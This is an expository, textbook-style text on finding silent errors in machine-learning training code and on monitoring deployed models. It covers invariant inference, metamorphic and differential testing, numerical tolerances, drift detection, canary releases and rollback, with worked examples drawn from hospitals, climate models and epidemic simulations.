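People have to think of the invariants in torchtest2 and write them down. TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training with Confidence*, instead derives them from training runs that are believed to be correct. It works in four steps:

1. It records which library functions a correct run calls and how the model's parameters change.
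2. It fits the records to general templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always happens during that one".
3. Where a rule holds only some of the time, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where it holds from those where it fails. It discards the rule if it finds none.
4. It checks a new training run against the remaining rules while the run is in progress.

The training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, shows why the third step matters. Hugging Face trained it in 2022 on 384 graphics processors, splitting most layers between processors but copying some small ones. The copies were supposed to stay identical, but an error in a library limited the size of their gradients on the first processor only. If a parameter is 0.500, the learning rate is 0.001, the gradient is 4 and the limit is 1, the first processor changes the parameter to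 0.499 and the others change it to 0.496. The copies drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed, because the loss and accuracy looked normal.

The rule that parameters should be equal across processors fails for every layer that is split. In the correct runs, it failed 38 times for each time it held, so a program that kept only rules that usually held would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule holds when the layer is copied and not split. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM error, the error took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

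TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training step of the error taking effect. Programs that monitored loss and accuracy for anomalies caught 2. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated number of training steps, which ended training early, and a fault in the code that saves the model. Both involved ordinary variables that TrainCheck doesn't record.

This doesn't make torchtest2 the worse tool, because torchtest2's second collection of real errors came from TrainCheck's evaluation, and 6 of those 20 errors came from the study that guided TrainCheck's design. TrainCheck also needs a complete training program and examples of correct ones, but torchtest2 can check a new model before either exists.

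The choice of examples limits which errors TrainCheck can find. With rules learned from five randomly chosen tutorials, it caught 76% of the 18 errors on average. One of those errors involved a design that appears in only 1 of the 15 available tutorials for the relevant library. If the example runs contain the same error as the run being checked, TrainCheck may learn the error as a rule. It also can't inspect compiled code, where some of the hardest silent errors occur.

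Few of TrainCheck's rules raise false alarms, but those alarms can still be a nuisance. When TrainCheck learned from five or six programs, fewer than 2% of its rules raised an alarm on programs without known errors. However, six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so the team kept only the 100 that seemed most useful. In one real case, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, and about half pointed to the error. Many of the others were easy to dismiss, such as a warning that the program never called a function its model didn't need.

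### Changing the input in a known way

In metamorphic testing, a programmer changes the input or the training data in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. The expected effect usually follows from the mathematics of the algorithm, so its absence suggests a bug in the code. Perturbation tests are similar, but they rely on a person's judgment that two inputs should get the same answer.

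In the logistic regression, each kilogram of body weight adds 0.02 to the sum s. If the programmer enters a patient's true weight of 80 kg, then 160 kg and 240 kg, and leaves the other inputs unchanged, s should rise by 1.6 each time. This must hold even though few people weigh 240 kg.

Now suppose that someone once added a line that treats any weight above 150 as pounds and converts it to kilograms.

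| Weight entered | s with correct code | s with the extra line | s with 0.2 instead of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −1.4 | −1.40 | 13 |
| 160 | 0.2 | −1.55 | 29 |
| 240 | 1.8 | −0.82 | 45 |

With the extra line, s falls by 0.15 and then rises by 0.73. Because the steps are unequal, the programmer can tell that the code is wrong without knowing the right risk for anyone. The error would matter for a patient who really weighs 160 kg, because the model would treat them as weighing 73 kg.

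In the last column, a misplaced decimal point makes the parameter ten times too large, but s still rises in equal steps of 16. The test can't detect this or any other error that preserves the relation, so testers usually combine several relations.

### An early trial on image classifiers

Dwarakanath and colleagues tried this approach on two programs that classify images, a support vector machine (which separates categories with a boundary) and the neural network ResNet. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes earlier trials on simpler classifiers, including one from 2011 that also used mutants.

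For the support vector machine, the relations are exact. For instance, the team rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same way and retrained the model. No prediction should change, because the method depends only on sums over all pixels, and the order of the pixels doesn't affect those sums.

ResNet is harder to test because training involves chance. The team swapped the colour channels of all the images, or turned and mirrored them, and retrained. A correct program should then reach about the same test loss. They counted a mutant as caught if the standard deviation of the loss across versions exceeded 9 at any point in training. In their runs of the correct code, it never exceeded 4.8. They also had to fix the random seed and avoid graphics processors, which gave varying results even with a fixed seed. The tests took 392 training runs and 163 days of computing time,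 even with only a tenth of the images.

Two other relations needed no retraining. The program subtracts each image's mean μ from every pixel x and divides by the standard deviation σ. If someone multiplies the whole image by a positive number k, then

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

so the prediction should be exactly the same. These quick tests caught two mutants, one of which the slow ones had missed.

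The team reports that the relations caught 20 of 28 mutants, or 71%. That total includes all 12 mutants of the support vector machine, but these were the same six errors counted once for each of two versions of the program, and all six made the program read the labels from the wrong column. The result for ResNet, 8 of 16, is probably a better guide than the total to how the method would do on varied errors.

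The relations missed all four mutants that changed ResNet's structure. A layer of the wrong size stays that size when the order of the colours changes, so the results still match one another.

### Comparing programs that should agree

A second program that does the same job can serve as an oracle. Developers of large models often have one already, because they write a simple version for a single processor before writing one that spreads the work over many. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *TTrace*, later called nnTrace, to compare the two. It starts both versions with the same parameters and data, runs one training step, and compares the intermediate results layer by layer.

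One error made the program look up the wrong numbers for some words when it ran on several processors. The loss differed from the correct version's by 3% only after 4,000 training steps, which would have taken a team 6 hours and 40 minutes. TTrace found the error in 54 seconds. It detected 3 new silent errors and all 11 known ones reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, and related software.

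An error in the first layer distorts the results of every later layer. To find the faulty layer, TTrace can give each pair of corresponding layers in the two programs the same fresh input, so that only the faulty layer's results differ.

### How much disagreement is too much?

Two correct programs rarely give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each sum rounds to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Spreading work over several processors changes the order of such additions. The 16-bit formats common in training make the differences larger, since one popular format keeps only two to three significant digits.

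A tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding and narrow enough to reveal programming errors. A fixed tolerance doesn't work well, because rounding differences build up from layer to layer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the expected difference in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers before it. A tolerance that suits the first layer could therefore raise false alarms at the hundredth.

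TTrace estimates a separate tolerance for each result. It runs the trusted program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them, and measures how far each result moves. In the plotted examples, errors in the code caused differences of around 100 times a single rounding step, while differences from rounding alone stayed close to one step.

Programming errors don't always change a model's outputs much more than rounding does. When Gwardys inserted an error that mixed up the texts in a batch, the outputs of one language model changed by 0.0000025. In an image model with no error, rounding on a graphics processor changed the outputs by 0.00017 of their typical size, which caused a false alarm. Gwardys removed the false alarm by repeating the check with more precise arithmetic, but the tool then also stopped reporting failures for three models whose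 inserted errors had effects about as large as the rounding.

### References from outside the code

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe *Plumbline*, a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released language models. Its designers object to comparing two runs of the same training software, because both runs may contain the same faulty code for a new model. Plumbline instead checks training against outside references, such as the model developer's own code and files.

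Where there is exactly one right answer, Plumbline requires an exact match. This applies, for example, to the words a model trains on and to the parameters it saves. For the gradients it computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the list of gradients from the program under test, g_ref is the list from the reference, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. It then measures two kinds of noise with the same formula. One is the difference between two identical runs, and the other is the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. The program fails if s is more than four times the larger of the two. If they are 0.002 and 0.005, the limit is 0.02.

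In runs without known defects, s was at most 3.44 times the noise, and in runs that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times. Runs failed only when s exceeded four times the noise, so the second group excludes defects too small to push s past that limit. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't show that the limit cleanly separates runs with defects from runs without them.

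In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training programs, 32 of them silent. Comparing parts of the training with a reference was the first method to reveal 29 of the silent ones. In one model, the training code skipped the marker that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop.

In another case, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, swapped the rows and columns of 32 parameter tables. The tables were square, so they still fitted and nothing crashed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training. An AI agent noticed the mistake while reading the code, and the comparison of gradients confirmed it.

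Comparing two programs can't reveal an error they share. Wen and colleagues note that programs share errors when the training software reuses the model developer's code, and that some models have no suitable reference. The number of errors a comparison catches depends heavily on the reference. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing results from ordinary and graphics processors would have missed 96% of the silent errors they discovered in PyTorch. For example, a function that wrongly changes a setting does so on both processors.

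### Seismic software

Scientists had the oracle problem long before neural networks, because they write simulations to find out things nobody knows. In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared commercial packages that process seismic data, the echoes that oil companies use to map underground rock. Different companies had written the packages independently, using the same published algorithms. Nine of the packages processed the same data with the same settings.

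In *The T Experiments*, Hatton (1997) reports that the software packages he compared agreed to six significant figures at the start of the calculation but to only one at the end. For example, two packages might both have 2.71828 at an early stage and finish with 2.7 and 3.1. Hatton considered other explanations and concluded that software errors caused the disagreement.

In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) also found that the average disagreement between packages grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random, so averaging the packages' outputs would not reliably remove them. The industry's software quality standards were better than average, so unusual carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

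Disagreement on this scale shows that most of the packages were inaccurate, but not which ones. A majority vote is risky because programmers working from the same description can misread it in the same way.

### Climate models

Researchers need to know whether a new compiler or computer has broken a climate model, but they cannot test this by checking that two versions produce the same weather. Weather is chaotic, so a rounding difference in the starting temperature leads to different storms within weeks.

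A group led by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research checks new versions of its climate model with an ensemble consistency test. The group runs the trusted version many times, each time changing the starting temperature by an amount far too small to affect the climate. The spread of the results shows how much a correct model's output can vary. The researchers then run the new version a few times and check whether its results fall within that spread.

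Suppose the trusted runs give an average temperature of 14.20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.02. A result of 14.23 from a new version is unremarkable, but 14.30 is five standard deviations from the average. When a test checks many quantities, some will look odd by chance. With 50 independent quantities and a limit of two standard deviations for each, a correct version has about a 90% chance of breaching at least one limit. The test therefore allows for a few breaches.

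Comparing a new version of the code with a trusted older one can only show that the two behave alike. If the trusted version contains an error, a new version that repeats the error will pass, and one that fixes it may fail. Short runs can also miss errors in slow processes, such as the circulation of the deep ocean.

### CovidSim

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London used an epidemic simulation, now known as CovidSim, to estimate that an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic could kill about half a million people in Britain. The forecast influenced the government's decision to impose a lockdown. When the team published a tidied version of the code, critics complained that it could give different results even with the same random seed.

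Stephen Eglen, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not part of the team, then ran the published code. His results differed only slightly from those in the original report, which was good evidence that the reported numbers came from the model and did not depend on a lucky run.

Eglen's results were weak evidence that the code was correct, because he ran the team's own program and any error in it would have affected his results too. A program written separately from the same description would have tested the code better, but it could not have tested the assumptions. If two error-free programs both use an infectious period of 20 days when the true figure is 5, they will produce matching peaks that are far too high.

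## Monitoring a model after deployment

Monitoring means continually comparing a model's predictions with actual events while the model is in use. An epidemic forecast with the wrong infectious period will miss the real peak however well programmers test its code, and the team can find this out only by comparing the forecast with events. But outcomes are often known late. The CHARTwatch team learns within days whether a patient deteriorated, while a bank may wait months to see whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

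### What a team can watch in the meantime

| What the team watches | Example from a hospital | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | This week's breathing rates, compared with last year's | A change in what a given breathing rate means |
| Prediction statistics | The share of patients rated high risk | Errors that cancel out across patients |
| Data-format checks | Impossible temperatures, empty fields, a file that is 12 hours old | Wrong values that look plausible |
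| Small labelled samples | A doctor's review of 200 recent cases | Small drops in accuracy, and rare groups |
| User reports | A nurse's complaint about repeated false alerts | Alerts that should have come and didn't |

Drift detection means comparing recent statistics with earlier ones to find a change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry works and found that many use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible value, the test compares the share of records at or below that value in the two periods, and reports the largest gap. If 60% of last year's patients took 18 breaths a minute or fewer, but only 45% of this week's did, the gap at 18 is 0.15.

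With 200 patients in each period, chance produces a gap above 0.136 about 5% of the time. With 100,000 in each, that threshold falls to 0.006, so a large hospital will get alarms about changes too small to matter. Testing many inputs also adds false alarms. A team that tested each of eCARTv5's 97 inputs daily, using a threshold that chance exceeds 1% of the time, would get about one false alarm a day.

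Labelled samples measure accuracy directly but imprecisely. If a model is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on 200 reviewed cases has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the team could easily miss a fall to 87%.

### Why a detected change says little about harm

Suppose two inputs to a logistic regression change. One is a billing code that has no effect on the model's predictions, and the other is lactate, which has a large effect. The numbers are invented, and "SD" is the input's usual standard deviation.

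| | Billing code | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | 3 SD | 0.2 SD |
| Model's parameter, per SD | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change in the sum s | 0 | 0.3 |
| New prediction for a patient at 20% risk | 20% | 25.2% |

A drift detector would rank the change in the billing code as far more urgent than the small change in lactate, although the billing code change affects nobody. If the hospital sends alerts above 25%, the lactate change triggers a new one. That alert is correct if the patient is sicker, but it could also be a false alarm caused by a new laboratory machine that reads slightly high.

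Even a large change in an important input can be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model that predicts income from 1994 census data. When the population changed from men to women, accuracy rose by 9.5 points. The paper counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, a drop that chance would rarely produce with 1,280 cases. This threshold reflects what the test can detect, so a 4-point drop counts as benign even though it means 40 more wrong predictions per thousand. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead defines harm as an excessive rise in expected loss above its starting level, which requires someone to decide how much is excessive.

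A model's predictions can also become less accurate without any change in the inputs. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with the same readings, every prediction will be about twice the true risk, and no test of the inputs can detect the error.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A team can estimate a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives four cases a 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 probability of deterioration, and anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes", then its answers have an estimated 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 chance of being right, or 80% on average. But this works only while the probabilities are accurate, and an unfamiliar input may lead a model to give a high probability to a wrong answer.

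Another method is to run a second model on the same task and count disagreements. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, though both may be wrong when they agree. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement rather than ordinary drift tests, which raise false alarms when a shift is harmless. Its algorithm provably detects deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes related methods, including one that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. It argues that none of them specifies how an organisation should respond.

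Importance weighting estimates a model's current accuracy from old records with known outcomes. For example, if the share of patients under 65 on a hospital ward fell from 70% to 30% after a nursing home opened nearby, the team would give each younger patient in the old records a weight of 30/70 = 0.43 and each older one a weight of 70/30 = 2.33. The weighted accuracy is correct if the model is as accurate within each age group as before. A fault in the pipeline can make that assumption false.

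### New patients or a broken data feed?

Suppose a ward treats 1,000 patients a month. Nurses skip the blood-pressure reading for 50 who seem well, and 2% of these deteriorate, compared with 8% of the other 950. A model trained on these records predicts a lower risk when the reading is missing. The number of missing readings then jumps from 50 to 300 a month.

The ward may have started admitting 250 patients recovering from minor operations in place of some of its usual patients, and nurses may rarely measure the new patients' blood pressure. The missing readings then reflect a real change in the patients. If the new patients' risk isn't 2%, retraining on their records can correct the model's estimate.

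Alternatively, a broken data feed may have lost 250 readings at random. About 20 of those patients will deteriorate, as will 1 of the original 50, making 21 cases among the 300 where the model predicts 6. Retraining on these records would lead the model to assign a 7% risk to patients with a missing reading. Once the feed was working again, the model would overestimate the risk of the 50 well patients by a factor of 3.5. The team should therefore repair the feed rather than retrain the model.

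The count of missing values is 300 whether a feed broke or the patient population changed, so the team needs other evidence to tell which happened. A broken feed often stops suddenly, interrupts other measurements from the same source, and leaves readings on the bedside monitor that never reached the database. A new patient population tends to differ in age and diagnosis too.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and gives an example with three possible explanations. An online shop's records show fewer visits from young users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older customers has temporarily skewed the figures, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed young users' behaviour, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, the fault needs repair. To find out which explanation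 is right, the engineer has to check the error logs, the age of the data and the marketing calendar.

### Reproducing the change on old records

A model can encounter new kinds of patients in the same week that a data feed breaks. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to handle both problems by recreating each change on old records with known outcomes.

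Their running example is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will not renew. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, or because the join that matches users with their listening records fails and fills in zeros. The team simulated both cases and tested two existing methods, importance weighting and optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each new record with old ones and uses their outcomes, assuming that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases the model flags.

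| Why recorded listening fell | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for one cause, but for the other it does worse than assuming no change. When both causes occur together, both methods do worse than assuming no change.

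The new method has four steps:

1. Use the pipeline's own logs to find out what changed, such as how many joins failed, how old the data are, or which version of the code processed each record.
2. Apply the same fault to the old records, at the same rate.
3. Weight the old records to match the current population, using only data that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

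The team can then repeat the test without one of the faults. The difference is the estimated benefit of repairing it:

gain = V(current population, all faults except j) − V(current population, all faults),

where V is the model's performance and j is the fault to repair. Suppose the blood-pressure model is 90% accurate on the old records, 86% after weighting, and 81% after the team also deletes the right share of readings. Its current accuracy is then about 81%. Repairing the feed should recover 5 points, but the other 4 come from the change in patients.

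### How well the estimates worked

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 tables from TableShift, a benchmark whose populations differ by factors such as region and hospital admission source. They added data on music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. They used linear models, decision trees and small neural networks.

The team simulated six faults: a missing field, a failed join, a snapshot of listening activity that was 7 or 14 days out of date, a delayed stream of events, a change in how one field was converted, and a new version of the code that processed only half the records. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

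| Fault and data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, TableShift | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Missing values, subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Missing values, loans | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Outdated snapshot, subscriptions | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

The new method did much better than the best alternative on TableShift, but only negligibly better on the loans. In a few cases it did worse. Its error in estimating the F1 score on loans with missing values was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change. When the fault was a changed conversion, recreating the fault without weighting the population did slightly better. With outdated snapshots, importance weighting estimated the AUC for subscriptions slightly better.

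Estimates of a repair's benefit were more consistent. Matching the current population reduced their average error for every combination of data, fault type and performance measure.

In a twelve-week simulation of the subscription model with five faults, the method was useful for prioritizing repairs. In week 6, correcting a changed code for payment methods would have helped most, while repairing a join that had failed for many users would have helped little. In week 12, refreshing the outdated listening data would have lowered F1. But the method did not detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults. Its cause is unknown, though the method would not detect any change in how often otherwise similar users leave.

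The main tests also favoured the method, because the researchers knew which faults they had inserted. When four faults occurred at once and the method was given only some of them, its errors grew as the number it was given fell. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault, which seems likely in a real incident. The method also needs good logs, so a hospital can't use it for failed joins it doesn't record.

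### Trying out a new model

A retrained model may have faults of its own. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two ways to limit the damage. In a shadow deployment, the new model runs on live data beside the old one, but nobody acts on its predictions. CHARTwatch's silent deployment was similar, but without an older model. In a canary release, the new model serves a small share of users first, and the team compares their results with everyone else's.

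Running a new model on live data without showing users its predictions puts no user at risk and can reveal faults in the live data pipeline. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tried this on software components for embodied agents, such as robots. In each run of the experiment, the method exposed 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 cases of changed behaviour that isolated testing had missed. The method requires computing power for two models, delays the new model's benefits, and can't show how people will respond to the new predictions.

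A canary release tests a new model on a small group of users first. Those users get worse predictions if the new model is bad, and the smaller the group, the longer it takes to gather enough evidence. Suppose a ward with 4,000 admissions a year uses the new model for 20% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, it needs about 470 patients in that group, which takes seven months. A company with millions of users can gather as many cases in minutes. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes automatic checks that compare a test group with a control group at each stage of a release. Meta also tracks how often each check's alarms are right and how many real problems it catches, which helps identify checks that mostly waste people's time.

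### Going back to the old model

Rollback means restoring the previous version. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a team can do this instantly by switching between two identical production systems, but it has to pay for both. A model also depends on particular input definitions and preparation code (*Reshaping the SDLC*), so the team may have to restore those too. If a hospital restored a model trained on its old troponin test but kept the code for the new test, the rollback could create a new error. If the patients have changed, the old model may be no better than the new one.

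Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested whether such precautions are worth their cost. Their system could retrain, alert a person or roll back. A retrained model first served 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old model stayed ready to return. They scored it on 13 streams of data as

correct predictions − C × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks),

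where C is the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions. When C was 1, removing the trial period, and with it any chance of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The trials had rejected or delayed many models that would have helped. In a related comparison, adding a trial to simple retraining reduced the worst temporary fall in accuracy on only 6 streams.

The precautions did better when the penalty for retraining was high. On each of four streams, there was a range of penalties where the full system beat regular retraining, retraining at every drift alarm, and never retraining. On one stream, that range was 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. But at the low penalty, the system scored below both kinds of retraining, even with subtly corrupted inputs, where rollback would be expected to help most. The score counts every error equally, so preventing a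 dangerous one earns no extra credit. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a trial period has no drawbacks.

### Refusing an input or handing it over

A deployed system can also withhold a prediction. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) proposes software around the model that checks whether each input is correctly formatted and familiar, and returns an error code instead of a prediction when it finds a problem. The program that requested the prediction can then respond to the code, for example by asking a nurse.

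The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to check whether the model's highest probability for any answer is below a threshold, and to refuse to answer if it is. This fails when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. The CLEAR tests showed that hospitals also cannot rely on language models to refuse on their own.

When a model declines to make a prediction, people have to handle the case. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients, and 50 of them fall among the 200 patients with the least confident predictions. If doctors assess those 200 instead, the model's error rate falls from 10% overall to 6.25% on the remaining 800. If the doctors misjudge 15% of their cases, they make 30 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 80. The 200 reviews therefore prevent 20 errors. If the doctors are so busy that they misjudge 25%, the total stays at 100. Handover can also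 fail when many cases arrive at once, as Waymo's did during the power cut.

### What organisations actually do

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 77% said they monitored their deployed systems: 47% mainly with automatic tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. The true share is probably lower, since people who care about monitoring are more likely to answer a survey about it. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners found that most deployed models were not monitored.

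Finding and fixing a problem took 1 to 2 days for 44% of the respondents and at least 3 days for about 40%. Those who described their difficulties mentioned false alarms, the work of setting thresholds, and tools that didn't fit their systems. According to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, engineers often use their own judgement to set alert rules, such as a warning when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and document them only in chat messages or private notes, so a colleague who gets the alert later may not know the reason for the limit.

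Abdelkader and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners and found that user feedback was the most common way to notice a failing model. Nineteen chose it, while 16 chose monitoring tools. When conditions change and a model starts to misbehave, 21 said they would retrain it and 17 chose alerts, but only one suggested undoing a recent change. The question's mention of changed conditions may have encouraged people to choose retraining. Still, a team that retrains by habit risks fitting its model to a broken data feed.

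These teams can get only limited help from the research, because about 13% of the works in Naveed and colleagues' review evaluated monitoring in an industrial setting. Most of the others used laboratory experiments or proposed a tool without formally evaluating it.
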